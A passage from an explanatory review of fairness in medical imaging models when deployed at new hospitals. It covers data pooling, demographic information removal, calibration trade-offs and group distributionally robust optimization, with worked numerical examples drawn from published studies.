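| A second shortcut also predicts the answer, balanced for color only | 56% |
| Color depends on both the digit and the shortcut variable, balanced | 0% |

The last two cases seem closer to real hospitals, which differ in patients' ages, scanners and treatments as well as in disease prevalence. Balancing the prevalence of one disease doesn't remove those other differences.

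Developers whose data include too few sick patients may add some from other sources instead of discarding healthy ones. Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, tried this with breast screening data from Newfoundland, where only 1.3% of examinations were suspicious. They added abnormal mammograms, but no normal ones, from two outside collections. The AUC on Newfoundland patients fell from 0.737 to between 0.620 and 0.644, and it was lowest when they added both collections. Every outside image in the training set was abnormal, so a model could classify these images just by recognizing their source. The researchers trained only the last step of an existing network and did not compare demographic groups.

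### More data against more shift

The hospital cue is not the only cost of pooling. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, describe a more general trade-off. More training data usually reduce error, but data from elsewhere can make the training distribution less like the deployment distribution. In their simplest illustration, a developer has n₁ local patients and adds others until the total is n. If d₁ and d₂ measure how far the local and outside data are from the deployment distribution, the distance for the pooled data is

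d = (n₁/n) × d₁ + (1 − n₁/n) × d₂

Suppose there are 1,500 local patients, and the distance is 0.1 for the local data (d₁) and 0.5 for the outside data (d₂). Adding 1,500 outside patients raises the combined distance to 0.3, and adding 4,500 raises it to 0.4. Real measures of distance do not generally combine as a weighted average like this, but Shen and colleagues prove that, under a certain condition, adding a source must increase the distance for a broad family of measures. A greater distance raises the theoretical upper limit on the error, though the actual error may still fall.

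The researchers tested the trade-off on eICU, a database of intensive care stays across the United States, by predicting deaths at 12 hospitals from the first 24 hours of data. Each hospital supplied 1,500 patients for training and 400 for testing. They used logistic regression, boosted decision trees and one neural network, a recurrent model called an LSTM. With logistic regression, adding patients from hospital 443 raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01.

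To choose sources in advance, Shen and colleagues trained a classifier to tell two hospitals' patients apart and used its average score as a measure of distance. Models tended to transfer worse between hospitals that were easier to tell apart, but the correlation was only −0.30. Differences in age, sex and race did not significantly predict how well a model transferred. For logistic regression at hospital 199, adding data from the three closest hospitals raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding data from the three most distant lowered it to 0.826. The LSTM benefited more from extra data, and at hospital 443 even data from the three most distant hospitals improved it slightly.

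Adding training data from the three closest hospitals reduced the gap in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served racial groups from 33 percentage points to 5 at hospital 443, but increased it from 20 to 45 at hospital 199. Hospital 199's patients are 96% white, so a test set of 400 would include only about seven Black patients, and one or two different predictions could account for much of the increase. The AUC results are more reliable, but they don't show whether the closest hospitals are the best choice for a minority group.

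### Choosing data to help a particular group

Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, looked for a way to make that choice. They used the same 12 hospitals and the same three types of model, and compared Black, white and "other" patients. They trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital, then added up to 1,000 from another and measured the change in each group's accuracy. With logistic regression, adding data from any other hospital to hospital 458's data improved accuracy for Black and white patients but almost always reduced it for the "other" group.

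Three plausible strategies for helping a group are to add data from the hospital where it makes up the largest share of patients, the hospital with the most patients from it, or the hospital where its members most resemble those at the target hospital. In tests with logistic regression, none of these three quantities (share, number and similarity) reliably predicted whether the group's accuracy would improve. Boosted trees gave similar results.

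The LSTM behaved differently. All three strategies were informative for Black patients, but not for the other groups. Adding data from any other hospital also tended to reduce the LSTM's overall accuracy more than it reduced that of the simpler models. This seems to conflict with Shen and colleagues' finding that the LSTM improved at hospital 443 even with the most distant data, but the two papers used different measures, accuracy and AUC, and only accuracy depends on the threshold. One neural network and one prediction task are too little evidence to conclude that representation matters less than people assume when training deep networks.

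Tan and colleagues found a better predictor in what they call mean discrepancy, the difference between the share of a group that the model predicts will die and the share that actually dies. It sets a limit on accuracy:

mean discrepancy ≤ 1 − accuracy

If a model predicts death for 2% of a group in which 10% die, it must be wrong about at least 8% of the group. In the minority groups, added data that reduced this gap tended to improve accuracy. This helps explain why counting patients from a group is not enough, since the added patients may have a very different death rate. But some association is to be expected, because the gap limits accuracy by definition. A developer also needs to know outcomes at the target hospital to calculate the gap.

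The researchers then combined data addition with recalibration, which adjusts a model's scores to match observed outcomes. The table shows the average percentage-point change in accuracy after adding data from the best, median and worst of the available hospitals.

| Added hospital | Recalibration | Black | Other | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | No | +4.2 | +6.1 | +2.3 |
| Best | Yes | +3.4 | +8.7 | +2.8 |
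| Median | No | +0.6 | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| Median | Yes | +1.5 | +0.1 | +2.2 |
| Worst | No | −4.1 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Worst | Yes | −5.9 | −13.0 | +1.2 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that the combination generally works best. With the best hospital, that is true for the white and "other" groups but not for Black patients. With the worst hospital, recalibration made the losses larger for both minority groups. This may be partly because the researchers recalibrated with only 200 patients, few of whom came from the smallest groups. The "best" rows are also biased upward, because the researchers identified the best hospital by its results. The highest of about a dozen noisy results would usually be positive even if the added data had no real effect.

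### What this means for "collect more diverse data"

Pooling data has clearly helped in some cases. In *CheXclusion*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained deep networks on MIMIC, CheXpert and the NIH images, separately and together. They measured the gap in true positive rates between the best-served and worst-served groups and averaged that gap over the labels.

| Training and test data | Gap by sex | Gap by age |
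|---|---|---|
| All three collections | 0.045 | 0.215 |
| CheXpert | 0.062 | 0.270 |
| MIMIC | 0.072 | 0.245 |
| NIH | 0.190 | 0.413 |

The pooled network had the smallest demographic gaps, which is the most direct evidence that combining sources can reduce them in deep networks. However, the researchers tested each network on images from its own training sources. They also averaged the pooled network's gaps over the eight labels that all three collections share, but averaged the other networks' gaps over 14. The NIH network's largest age gap was for emphysema, which is not among the eight. Testing all the networks on the same images and labels, one hospital at a time, would show how much of the improvement comes from pooling.

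Pooling may also help at hospitals that supplied no data. In Indiana, Zech and colleagues' pooled network had an AUC of 0.815, compared with 0.756 and 0.725 for the networks each trained on data from a single hospital, although the confidence intervals overlap. In the census data, an income model trained on national data also had smaller racial gaps in unseen states than models trained on single states.

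Outside data are most useful when local data are scarce. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) estimates how many local patients' data would be as useful as the outside data. For five of the paper's intensive care databases, the estimate was roughly 1,500 to 15,000 patients, and the outside data no longer helped once a hospital had about 10,000 to 50,000 patients of its own. For two predictions in a database of children's intensive care, the outside data were only as useful as data from about 100 local patients. These estimates come from boosted models, and the paper does not measure fairness.

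A developer can therefore diversify a training set by adding hospitals or by making sure that each hospital supplies both sick and healthy patients from every group. Just adding hospitals can strengthen the shortcut. If a third hospital with 10% ill patients contributed another 1,000 people to the example, all from the smaller group, the training data would look more diverse, but the accuracy of the rule "ill if from A" would rise from 85% to 87%. Adding another 200 ill patients from hospital B instead would reduce it to 77%.

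## Does removing information about race, sex or age help in new settings?

Removing information about a protected attribute can make a network fairer in new hospitals, but not reliably, and it often makes the scores less well calibrated. If a network uses signs of a patient's age as a shortcut to predict disease, its predictions for some age groups may get worse where age and disease are related differently. A network that cannot detect age would avoid this problem. The largest test, a 2024 chest X-ray study by Yang and colleagues, had encouraging results. But other researchers have proved that removal has a drawback when the data does not shift, and their experiments suggest that it helps only with some kinds of shift.

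### Measuring what a representation reveals

To find out how much a network encodes about an attribute, researchers freeze its weights and compute the representation R = h(X) of each image X. They then train a small model, called a probe, to predict the attribute from R, and use the probe's AUC on new patients as the measure.

Yang and colleagues used logistic regression as their probe. It relies on a weighted sum of the numbers in R, so it can miss information. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, altered the representations of a chest X-ray network to hide patients' sex from linear probes. The AUC of a linear probe fell from 0.998 to 0.683, but a probe with one hidden layer still reached 0.994.

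As with traces of the hospital, a high AUC does not prove that the network uses the information, and it does not always indicate a shortcut. If a disease is more common in older patients, signs of the disease are evidence of age, so a network that uses only those signs will still encode some information about age.

### Adversarial removal

The best-known removal method trains two networks with opposing goals. While the main network learns to diagnose, a second, smaller network d, the adversary, learns to predict the group a from the representation. The objective is

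minimize over h and g, maximize over d: (1/n) × Σ [ℓ(g(h(xᵢ)), yᵢ) − λ × ℓ(d(h(xᵢ)), aᵢ)]

The first penalty is for wrong diagnoses and the second is for the adversary's wrong guesses about the group. Training adjusts the adversary's weights to reduce the second penalty, and adjusts the layers in h to reduce the first penalty and increase the second. The number λ sets how much increasing the second penalty counts when adjusting h.

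Suppose that when the representation reveals the group, the average diagnostic penalty is 0.30 and the adversary gives the correct group a probability of 0.9, for a penalty of 0.11. With λ = 1, the objective is 0.30 − 0.11 = 0.19. If hiding the group raises the diagnostic penalty to 0.35 but reduces the adversary to chance between two equal groups, its penalty rises to 0.69. The objective then falls to 0.35 − 0.69 = −0.34. Because training minimizes the objective, it favors hiding the group even though the diagnoses are slightly worse.

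This method is called a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN). A conditional version, CDANN, hides the group separately among sick and healthy patients, so it allows the proportion of sick patients to differ between groups.

### What complete removal would achieve

If R contains no information about the group, then neither do the scores and decisions computed from it. The network flags the same share of every group, which is demographic parity. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, set out what this costs when prevalence differs. The groups' error rates must then add up to at least the difference in prevalence:

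error(a) + error(b) ≥ |p(a) − p(b)|

For example, suppose 40% of older and 20% of younger patients have pneumonia, and a network satisfies demographic parity by flagging 30% of each group. Even if it ranks the patients in each group perfectly, it misses a quarter of the sick older patients and wrongly flags an eighth of the healthy younger ones, which violates equalized odds. The error rate is 10% in each group, and the sum of the two rates, 20%, is the lowest possible under demographic parity.

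Conditional removal leads to equalized odds instead. It is also more stable when prevalence changes, as Asiaee and Aryan showed for equalized odds in general. Parikh and colleagues trained models on tabular data with equal prevalence in both groups, then tested them on data with unequal prevalence. With complete removal as the goal, the demographic parity gap rose from 0.02 to 0.19. With conditional removal, the equalized odds gap stayed small (from 0.05 to 0.03), although the demographic parity gap rose from 0.01 to 0.32.

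They also tested both kinds of removal on detecting edema in CheXpert X-rays. They used fair normalizing flows, a method that reshapes the representations until the groups' distributions nearly match. To make prevalence differ more between the sexes, they discarded half of the images of women with edema from both the training and test data.

| | AUC for edema | Probe's AUC for sex | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Calibration gap |
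|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Removal overall | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Removal among the sick and the healthy separately | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The calibration gap here is the difference between women and men in how far the average score is from the true prevalence. Both kinds of removal reduced both error gaps with little loss of AUC, but the scores became too high for women and too low for men. On a Dutch census task, where prevalence differed more, overall removal was far more harmful, lowering the AUC from 0.90 to 0.71 and raising the equalized odds gap from 0.05 to 0.31.

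Adversarial training often fails to remove information about the group. Parikh and colleagues trained DANN and CDANN on the same X-rays at eight adversary strengths, and new probes still recovered sex with an AUC of about 0.95. The information may therefore remain even when the adversary can no longer guess the group during training. Fairness gaps sometimes shrank anyway, in some cases because the diagnoses had become worse. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier removal methods succeeded because they too removed the information incompletely, discarding excess information about the group but keeping what is useful for diagnosis.

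### 3,456 networks in new hospitals

Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 networks on the MIMIC chest X-rays from Boston, one for each combination of four labels (no finding, effusion, pneumothorax and cardiomegaly), four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex and race together), six training methods, 12 settings per method and three random starts. The six methods were ordinary training, DANN, CDANN, two that count small or poorly served groups more heavily, and one that averages the network's weights over the course of training.

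They measured how often a network classed ill patients as healthy or missed a specific disease, the errors most likely to delay treatment. They compared these error rates between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80, Black and white patients, women and men, and Black women and white men. On new images from the Boston collection, the gaps between the two age groups reached 30 percentage points.

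Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly also tended to have larger fairness gaps in Boston. The correlation was 0.82 for age and the "no finding" label, 0.81 for age and cardiomegaly, 0.71 for race and effusion, and 0.59 for sex and pneumothorax. These results are consistent with the networks using demographic shortcuts, but they do not prove it, because the networks also differed in their training settings, which may have affected both encoding and fairness.

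The corrections worked well as long as the images came from Boston. With ordinary training, the share of cardiomegaly cases that the networks missed differed by about 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest patients. DANN and one of the reweighting methods could close this gap while keeping a similar AUC. The researchers found the same pattern when they judged performance by the lowest AUC of any group, and when they trained networks on 14 labels at once.

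They then tested the networks on five other collections, two from NIH and one each from Stanford, Spain and Vietnam. Networks with a higher AUC in Boston generally had a higher AUC elsewhere. Fairness was much less predictable. In five of the 16 combinations of a label and an attribute, networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. Even a correction that removes the gap in Boston may therefore leave one in other settings.

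This is a problem for a developer who has only Boston data and must choose one network to sell to other hospitals. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing. They first excluded networks whose AUC was more than 5% below that of the best network with ordinary training. For each rule, they calculated how much larger the chosen network's gap was in the new collection than the smallest gap there among the remaining networks, and averaged this over 42 combinations of collection, label and attribute.

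Choosing the network that encoded least about the attribute led to smaller gaps elsewhere, on average, than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. This may be because a network can have a small gap in Boston when several of its biases happen to cancel out there, whereas a network that encodes little about the attribute is less able to use it as a shortcut elsewhere. When the researchers compared training methods using each one's fairest network in Boston, DANN had the smallest average gap in the new collections.

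These averages are less certain than the reported p-values suggest. Yang and colleagues give p-values as small as 10⁻¹¹⁷, which a rank test on 42 combinations cannot produce, so they seem to have counted 1,000 random resamples of the data as independent observations. The results also provide more evidence about age and sex than about race. Of the five new collections, only Stanford's recorded race, so race was involved in only eight of the 42 combinations, all with the same patients.

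### The cost to calibration

Making error rates more equal also made calibration less equal. For the "no finding" label, Yang and colleagues measured each group's calibration error, the average difference between the network's scores and the share of patients who were truly healthy. Networks with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration error. The correlation between the two gaps was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex, −0.64 for race and −0.45 for sex and race together.

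Such a conflict is likely wherever prevalence differs between groups, according to Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem. The conflict matters most if doctors read the score as a risk. After a correction, a score of 0.3 might mean a 20% risk for younger patients and a 40% risk for older ones, so a doctor who orders a scan for everyone above 0.3 would apply different standards to the two groups. The fairer networks also did worse on two measures that depend on how many of the positive predictions are correct.

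### Why removal cannot be both effective and harmless without a shift

The Boston results suggest that removal can leave performance almost unchanged on data from the training source. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones and colleagues proved that some loss is unavoidable. As before, the image consists of disease features X_Z and group features X_A, and the data are biased if X_A helps to predict the label Y even when X_Z is known. R₀ is the representation from ordinary training, and R₁ is the representation after removal. I(U; V) is mutual information, the amount by which knowing V reduces uncertainty about U, and is zero when the two are independent.

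Removal is **effective** if ordinary training would have encoded the group and the new representation does not:

I(A; R₀) > I(A; R₁) = 0, in the training distribution

It is **harmless** if the new representation is as informative about the label as the whole image:

I(Y; R₁) = I(Y; X_Z, X_A), in the deployment distribution

The proof has four steps:

1. R₁ contains no information about the group, so it cannot depend on X_A. It can depend only on X_Z.
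2. Ordinary training keeps the features that help to predict the label and ignores the rest. It therefore encodes the group only if X_A adds something to X_Z, so removal can be effective only if the training data are biased.
3. The information in the image is the sum of two parts: I(Y; X_Z, X_A) = I(Y; X_Z) + I(Y; X_A | X_Z). Since the network computes R₁ from X_Z, I(Y; R₁) cannot be larger than the first part. Removal can be harmless only if the second part is zero, which means that the deployment data are unbiased.
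4. If the two distributions are the same, the data would have to be both biased and unbiased, which is impossible.

Removing information about age can make a network less accurate. Suppose that equal numbers of older and younger patients have the same ambiguous X-ray result, and that 60% of the older patients and 30% of the younger ones are sick. A network that can detect age, and flags patients whose risk is above 50%, flags only the older ones. Its predictions are correct for 60% of the older patients and 70% of the younger ones. Without age, the network flags nobody, because the average risk is 45%. Its predictions are still correct for 70% of the younger patients, but for only 40% of the older ones.

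The result reverses if the network moves to a hospital where the risk for such patients is 30% in both groups. The network that uses age still flags every older patient and is wrong about 70% of them, while the network without age is right about 70% of patients in each group. Removing group information therefore helps only if the connection between group and disease is misleading in the new setting, and a developer who removes it assumes that the connection will be misleading.

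The second step of the proof assumes that ordinary training uses group features only when they improve the best possible prediction. Jones and colleagues accept that this assumption can fail if a network has too little data or training, in which case removing group information might help even without a shift, but they doubt that this matters for today's large networks. However, Nagarajan and colleagues showed that networks can learn a shortcut even when another feature completely determines the label, so such failures may be more common than the proof suggests.

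The first step depends on the assumption that disease features reveal nothing about the group. When prevalence differs between groups, these features do reveal something, as Parikh and colleagues point out, so removing all group information also removes some information about the disease. This makes the loss larger, so it doesn't strengthen the case for removal.

The theorem does not quantify the loss. It covers only complete removal and concerns information rather than fairness gaps, so it is compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding in Boston that incomplete removal reduced the gaps but made calibration worse.

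### Experiments with artificial shifts

Jones and colleagues then tested when removal helps, in 660 training runs on the five medical datasets from their earlier work on separability (how easily a network can identify a patient's group). They compared ordinary training with an adversarial method and a conditional version of it. To create a shift, they altered the training data for half of the sick patients in one group by blurring the images, discarding the patients, or relabeling them as healthy. These changes correspond to differences between groups in how the disease looks, how common it is and how people label it. They did not alter the test data.

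When nothing was altered, removing information about group membership never improved accuracy for either group. It hurt accuracy most where separability was low, perhaps because the signs of group membership in those images overlap with the signs of disease, so removing the first also removes the second.

Under distribution shift, removing group information clearly helped only when one group's training images were blurred and the groups were easy to tell apart. In that case, it made the network more accurate for the group with blurred images. It helped little when the researchers had discarded or relabeled patients. When the groups were hard to tell apart, it reduced accuracy for both, however the data had been altered. The conditional version gave similar results.

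The researchers assumed that the original datasets were unbiased, which is probably not true, and real shifts are more complicated than a blur. They also used the same training settings for every dataset, so careful tuning might have improved the results. Still, the experiments give a reason to expect that removing information about race, sex or age will work better on chest X-rays, where groups are easiest to tell apart, than on photographs of skin or eyes.

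This also brings the results closer to those of Yang and colleagues. All the new collections in their study were chest X-rays, and images from different hospitals differ in appearance as well as in patients. They also tried 12 settings for each method and measured gaps, whereas Jones and colleagues measured accuracy. Yang and colleagues trained networks on skin and eye images too, and the age gap in missed eye disease reached 43 points. But they tested those networks only on data from the training source, so we cannot conclude from their study that removal helps with photographs of skin or eyes in a new setting.

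### Foundation models with weaker encoding but larger gaps

Many developers now freeze a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of images, and train a small addition on top instead of training a whole network. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues tested whether the choice of addition affects fairness in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (August 2026). They used RAD-DINO, a chest X-ray model with 12 layers, and trained additions on 332,249 MIMIC images to recognize eight conditions.

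The most accurate addition combined information from four of the layers, and the choice of layers greatly affected how strongly it encoded race. The probe's AUC was 0.86 to 0.88 with layers 2 to 5, depending on the racial group, and about 0.95 with layers 9 to 12. The largest differences between groups occurred with layers 2 to 5 and with an evenly spaced set (3, 6, 9 and 12), which encoded race almost as strongly as layers 9 to 12 did. If encoding race caused unfairness, layers 2 to 5 should have produced the smallest differences. Gupta and colleagues found no consistent connection between encoding and fairness.

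The early layers still encoded race well, so the study did not test removing that information. It also used a single collection and did not include a new hospital. But it shows that a developer cannot judge how fair a foundation model is just by probing it for race.

The results differ from those of Yang and colleagues partly because the two studies used different measures. Yang and colleagues measured error rates, while Gupta and colleagues compared groups by AUC, which depends only on how the network ranks the patients within each group. Suppose a network uses a demographic shortcut, detecting signs of age and adding 0.1 to every older patient's score. The older patients' AUC stays the same because their ranking doesn't change. At a shared threshold, however, more of them get a positive prediction, so their true and false positive rates can both rise.

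Real models often behave in this way. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray classifiers built on features from nine frozen networks, including RAD-DINO. Within each of two American hospitals, no classifier had a statistically significant racial difference in AUC, but the false positive rate differed significantly between racial groups in 107 classifiers at one hospital and 54 at the other. At the first hospital, the typical difference was 12 extra false positives per 100 images without the condition, and at the second it was 6. One of the image collections was MIMIC, so some of the racial gaps in AUC that Gupta and colleagues compared may be due to chance.

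Lotfinia and colleagues found the same pattern when they built classifiers on a network with random weights and on networks trained on racially balanced data. Differences at the threshold can therefore arise without a large network that has learned to encode race, although a classifier can still detect some information about race from random features. The researchers suggest that hospitals examine the threshold for each group before retraining a model.

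### Erasing the information directly

Comparing networks that happen to encode more or less about a group doesn't show what causes the difference in fairness. Askari and Golnari instead erased sex, race and age from the representations of two foundation models, then trained small neural networks on CheXpert with and without the erasure. They used LEACE, which edits a finished representation so that a linear classifier can no longer recover a chosen attribute.

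The outcome was the share of sick patients whom the network classed as healthy. With BiomedCLIP, this share was 16.7 percentage points higher for patients under 40 than for the largest age group before erasure, and 5.4 points higher after it. With RAD-DINO, the gap fell only from 13.6 points to 10.1. The AUC for disease dropped by about 0.02 with BiomedCLIP and 0.01 with RAD-DINO. Among patients over 80, the share with BiomedCLIP went from 2.7 points below that of the largest age group to 3.5 points above it. The gap between Black and white patients shrank from 9.5 points to 4.4, but with only three training runs this could be chance.

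This is better evidence than a correlation that encoded age contributes to unfairness. But it doesn't show whether erasing age would help at new hospitals, because the test images also came from CheXpert. Askari and Golnari also used the test patients' images and attributes to fit the erasure, because they wanted to study its effect rather than propose it as a product.

These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Encoding race, sex or age seems to contribute to some gaps between groups, especially between age groups in chest X-rays, but gaps also have other causes, and a network that encodes these attributes weakly can still be unfair. A developer who has several equally accurate X-ray networks and no data from the next hospital has some reason to prefer the one that encodes them least. Outside chest X-rays, the evidence gives little reason to choose a network this way.

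### Attributes that matter medically

Age, sex and sometimes ancestry are relevant to diagnosis, so removing information about them can make predictions worse. Breast cancer, for example, is far more common in women, so a network that ignores sex would predict it less accurately in every hospital. Yang and colleagues accept this, and suggest that a network's reliance on an attribute should match the attribute's true causal effect on the disease, which may be anywhere from zero to large. They point out that much of the effect of race may be indirect, for example through income, and may therefore vary between places and over time.

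No one can tell from the training data alone which part of the connection to keep, so Jones and Glocker leave that decision to someone with medical knowledge. No removal method can determine which part to keep, because these methods are designed only to hide the attribute.

Conditional removal avoids part of the problem by allowing prevalence to differ, but it can hide differences in severity. Suppose doctors tend to diagnose one group later, so its sick members have more advanced disease. To give both groups' sick patients the same distribution of representations, the network must represent an advanced case in one group the same way as a milder case in the other. Parikh and colleagues warn that a given representation then corresponds to different severities in the two groups.

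Another approach is to remove the attribute and then add it back in a controlled way. *FairREAD* (2024) uses adversarial training to strip demographic information from the image representation, then combines the result with the patient's recorded attributes. The network can then no longer infer the patient's group from the image, but it still receives their age and sex directly. This suits medically useful attributes, but it loses the protection that removal was supposed to provide. If the network learns that a disease is common in older patients at one hospital, it can wrongly apply that rule at another.

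### Equality by serving everyone worse

A fairness gap can shrink because the network gets better for one group or worse for another. If a network detects 90% of sick patients in one group and 80% in the other, a correction that brings both to 78% closes the gap, but more sick patients in both groups go undetected. Critics call this levelling down. It is hard to defend in medicine because the patients who lose a correct diagnosis get nothing in return.

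Removal methods can make a network less accurate, because destroying information is an easy way to hide a patient's group. In the extreme case, a network that gives every patient the same score reveals nothing about sex and has no gap in error rates, but it is useless. In an exploratory test on edema, Parikh and colleagues found that one erasure method lowered the probe's AUC for sex almost exactly to chance, but also lowered the AUC for edema from 0.84 to about 0.75. Jones and colleagues found that, on data without a shift, removal often made the network less accurate for both groups.

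Yang and colleagues took some precautions against this. They excluded networks with a low overall AUC before comparing the selection rules, and in Boston the corrected networks kept a similar AUC even for the worst-served group. But a network can keep its AUC and still miss more patients at its threshold. When they compared selection rules and training methods in new hospitals, they also reported only the size of the gap, not each group's error rate. It is therefore unclear whether the groups that these networks served worst in Boston were better off elsewhere, or whether the gap was smaller only because the other groups did worse.

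## Can a network be trained to stay fair in settings it has never seen?

Training can make a network's fairness more stable, but the known methods protect against only some kinds of shift, and independent comparisons have found no reliable advantage over ordinary training. A developer often has no data from the next hospital that will use the network, so the method has to work with the training data alone. Of the 26 methods in the table in *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts*, 13 need only the training data, and nine of those address only covariate shift.

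Without data from the new setting, a developer has to assume something about it. According to *Rural Readiness* (2026), researchers usually assume that the new data are close to the training data by some measure of distance, or that they are a mixture of the data sources already seen. The best-known method for protecting small groups relies on the mixture assumption. *Rural Readiness* proposes a framework that is not limited to these two cases.

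### Minimizing the loss of the worst-served group

Instead of the average penalty, or loss, over all examples, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, minimize the average loss of whichever group has the highest one:

minimize over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

Here θ is the network's weights and L_g is the average loss in group g. This method is called group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO. Each group usually combines an attribute with an outcome, such as older patients who are sick or older patients who are healthy.

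If a new setting contains the same groups in different proportions, its average loss is a weighted average of the group losses L_g, so it cannot be higher than the largest of them. Lowering the largest loss therefore lowers this upper bound for every mixture of the groups. With groups defined by age and diagnosis, the bound still holds if the number of older patients changes, or if the diagnosis becomes more or less common among them. It may not hold with a new scanner, which changes the images within each group. The bound also doesn't require the groups' losses to be equal.

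During training, the program keeps a weight q_g for each group and updates it after each step. Sha, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FAST-CAD*, write the update as

new q_g = q_g × exp(η × L_g) / Σⱼ qⱼ × exp(η × Lⱼ)

where η sets the speed of the change. Suppose there are two groups and η is 1.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Weight before the update | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average loss | 0.30 | 0.90 |
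| Weight × exp(loss) | 0.67 | 1.23 |
| Weight after the update | 0.35 | 0.65 |

In the next change to the network, group b's loss then counts almost twice as much as group a's. If the losses stayed the same, another update would raise group b's weight to 0.77. The weights stop changing once the two losses are equal. Real updates are much smaller. Sha and colleagues' rule for η gives about 0.016 for 12 groups and 10,000 steps.

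Group DRO can fail with large networks because they can memorize their training data. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, which leaves the update nothing to correct. Sagawa and colleagues found that networks trained in the ordinary way classified at least 99.9% of training images correctly in every group. On new images, their accuracy in the worst group was only 60.0% for Waterbirds and 41.1% for CelebA. With the usual training settings, group DRO raised this accuracy to 76.9% for Waterbirds but left it at 41.1% for CelebA.

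The remedy was to stop the networks from memorizing the training data. On CelebA, group DRO reached 86.7% worst-group accuracy with a penalty on large weights 1,000 times stronger than usual. The same penalty reduced worst-group accuracy under ordinary training to 37.8%. A network that cannot fit every training example has to make some errors, and ordinary training puts them in the smallest group, where they hardly affect the average. Stopping the training early had a similar effect.

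Sagawa and colleagues then tuned each method separately, choosing the settings with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. They included a simpler method that shows the network the same number of examples from each group. In the third dataset, MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A network can use words such as "never" as a shortcut because they often appear in contradictions.

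| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points compared with ordinary training. Sampling the groups equally produced most of the improvement on both image datasets, but it failed on MultiNLI, where it seems to have overemphasized the rarest group. Group DRO can instead reduce a group's weight once its loss falls.

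Small groups need extra protection because a network's accuracy drops more from training examples to new ones in small groups than in large ones. On Waterbirds, it fell by 15.4 points in the smallest group, which had 56 training images, and by 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 and 0.03 for a group of 5,600. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

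All these test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples. The results are good evidence that group DRO helps when known groups appear in new proportions, but they do not show whether it helps at a new hospital.

Sha and colleagues combined group DRO with adversarial removal to detect strokes from video and sound. They generated 2,430 artificial patients in 12 groups defined by age, gender and posture. The method reduced the fairness gap by 63%, and the worst-served group was within 1.7% of the average. The training and test patients came from the same simulation, so the experiment did not test fairness under distribution shift. Sha and colleagues also report good results for 860 other subjects under different conditions.

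### Treating a shift as a change in the network's weights

A method that prepares a network for more general shifts has to represent them somehow. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Chasing Fairness Under Distribution Shift*, represent a shift as a small change in the network's weights. Their measure of fairness is demographic parity. With M for a group's average score and Δ for its change after the shift, the identity that Yang and colleagues applied to X-ray networks implies that

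|M_Q(a) − M_Q(b)| ≤ |M_P(a) − M_P(b)| + |Δ(a)| + |Δ(b)|

This inequality is exact, so if a network has a small gap in training and its average score changes little in each group, its gap in deployment must also be small.

The developer can measure the first term on the right but not the two changes. Jiang and colleagues link these changes to the weights in three steps:

1. Pair the training examples with deployment examples and move each training example to its partner. The moved data now have the deployment distribution. This step is exact, and the mathematics of optimal transport finds the pairing with the least total movement.
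2. If the movements are small, the average loss changes by approximately the gradient with respect to the data times the movement. A gradient measures how fast a quantity changes in each direction.
3. If the weights change slightly while the data stay the same, the average loss changes by approximately the gradient with respect to the weights times the change in the weights. There are many weights but only one number to match, so some change in the weights has the same effect as the shift, unless this gradient is zero.

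Suppose a model has a single weight, f(x) = θ × x, where θ is 0.2. If group a's average input is 2, its average score is 0.4. If the average input rises to 2.5 in a new setting, the average score rises to 0.5. Changing θ to 0.25 and keeping the old data would also give 0.5, so a shift of 0.5 in the input has the same effect on the average score as a change of 0.05 in the weight.

In a deep network, steps 2 and 3 are only approximations that get worse as the shift grows. The match also applies to only one average, so predictions for individual patients may still differ. Another difficulty is that the gradient of the loss approaches zero as training finishes. Jiang and colleagues remark that models that are not well trained easily satisfy the nonzero condition. Their method uses the gradient of each group's average score, which need not be zero when training finishes.

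Nobody knows in advance which change in the weights corresponds to the next setting, so the method considers the worst change of size ρ or less. For group a, the penalty is

R(a) = max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of [M_P(a; θ + ε) − M_P(a; θ)] ≈ ρ × ‖g_a‖

where ε is the change in the weights and g_a is the gradient of the group's average score. In the one-weight example, g_a is 2, so with ρ = 0.05 the penalty is 0.1, exactly the change that the shift caused. The full objective is

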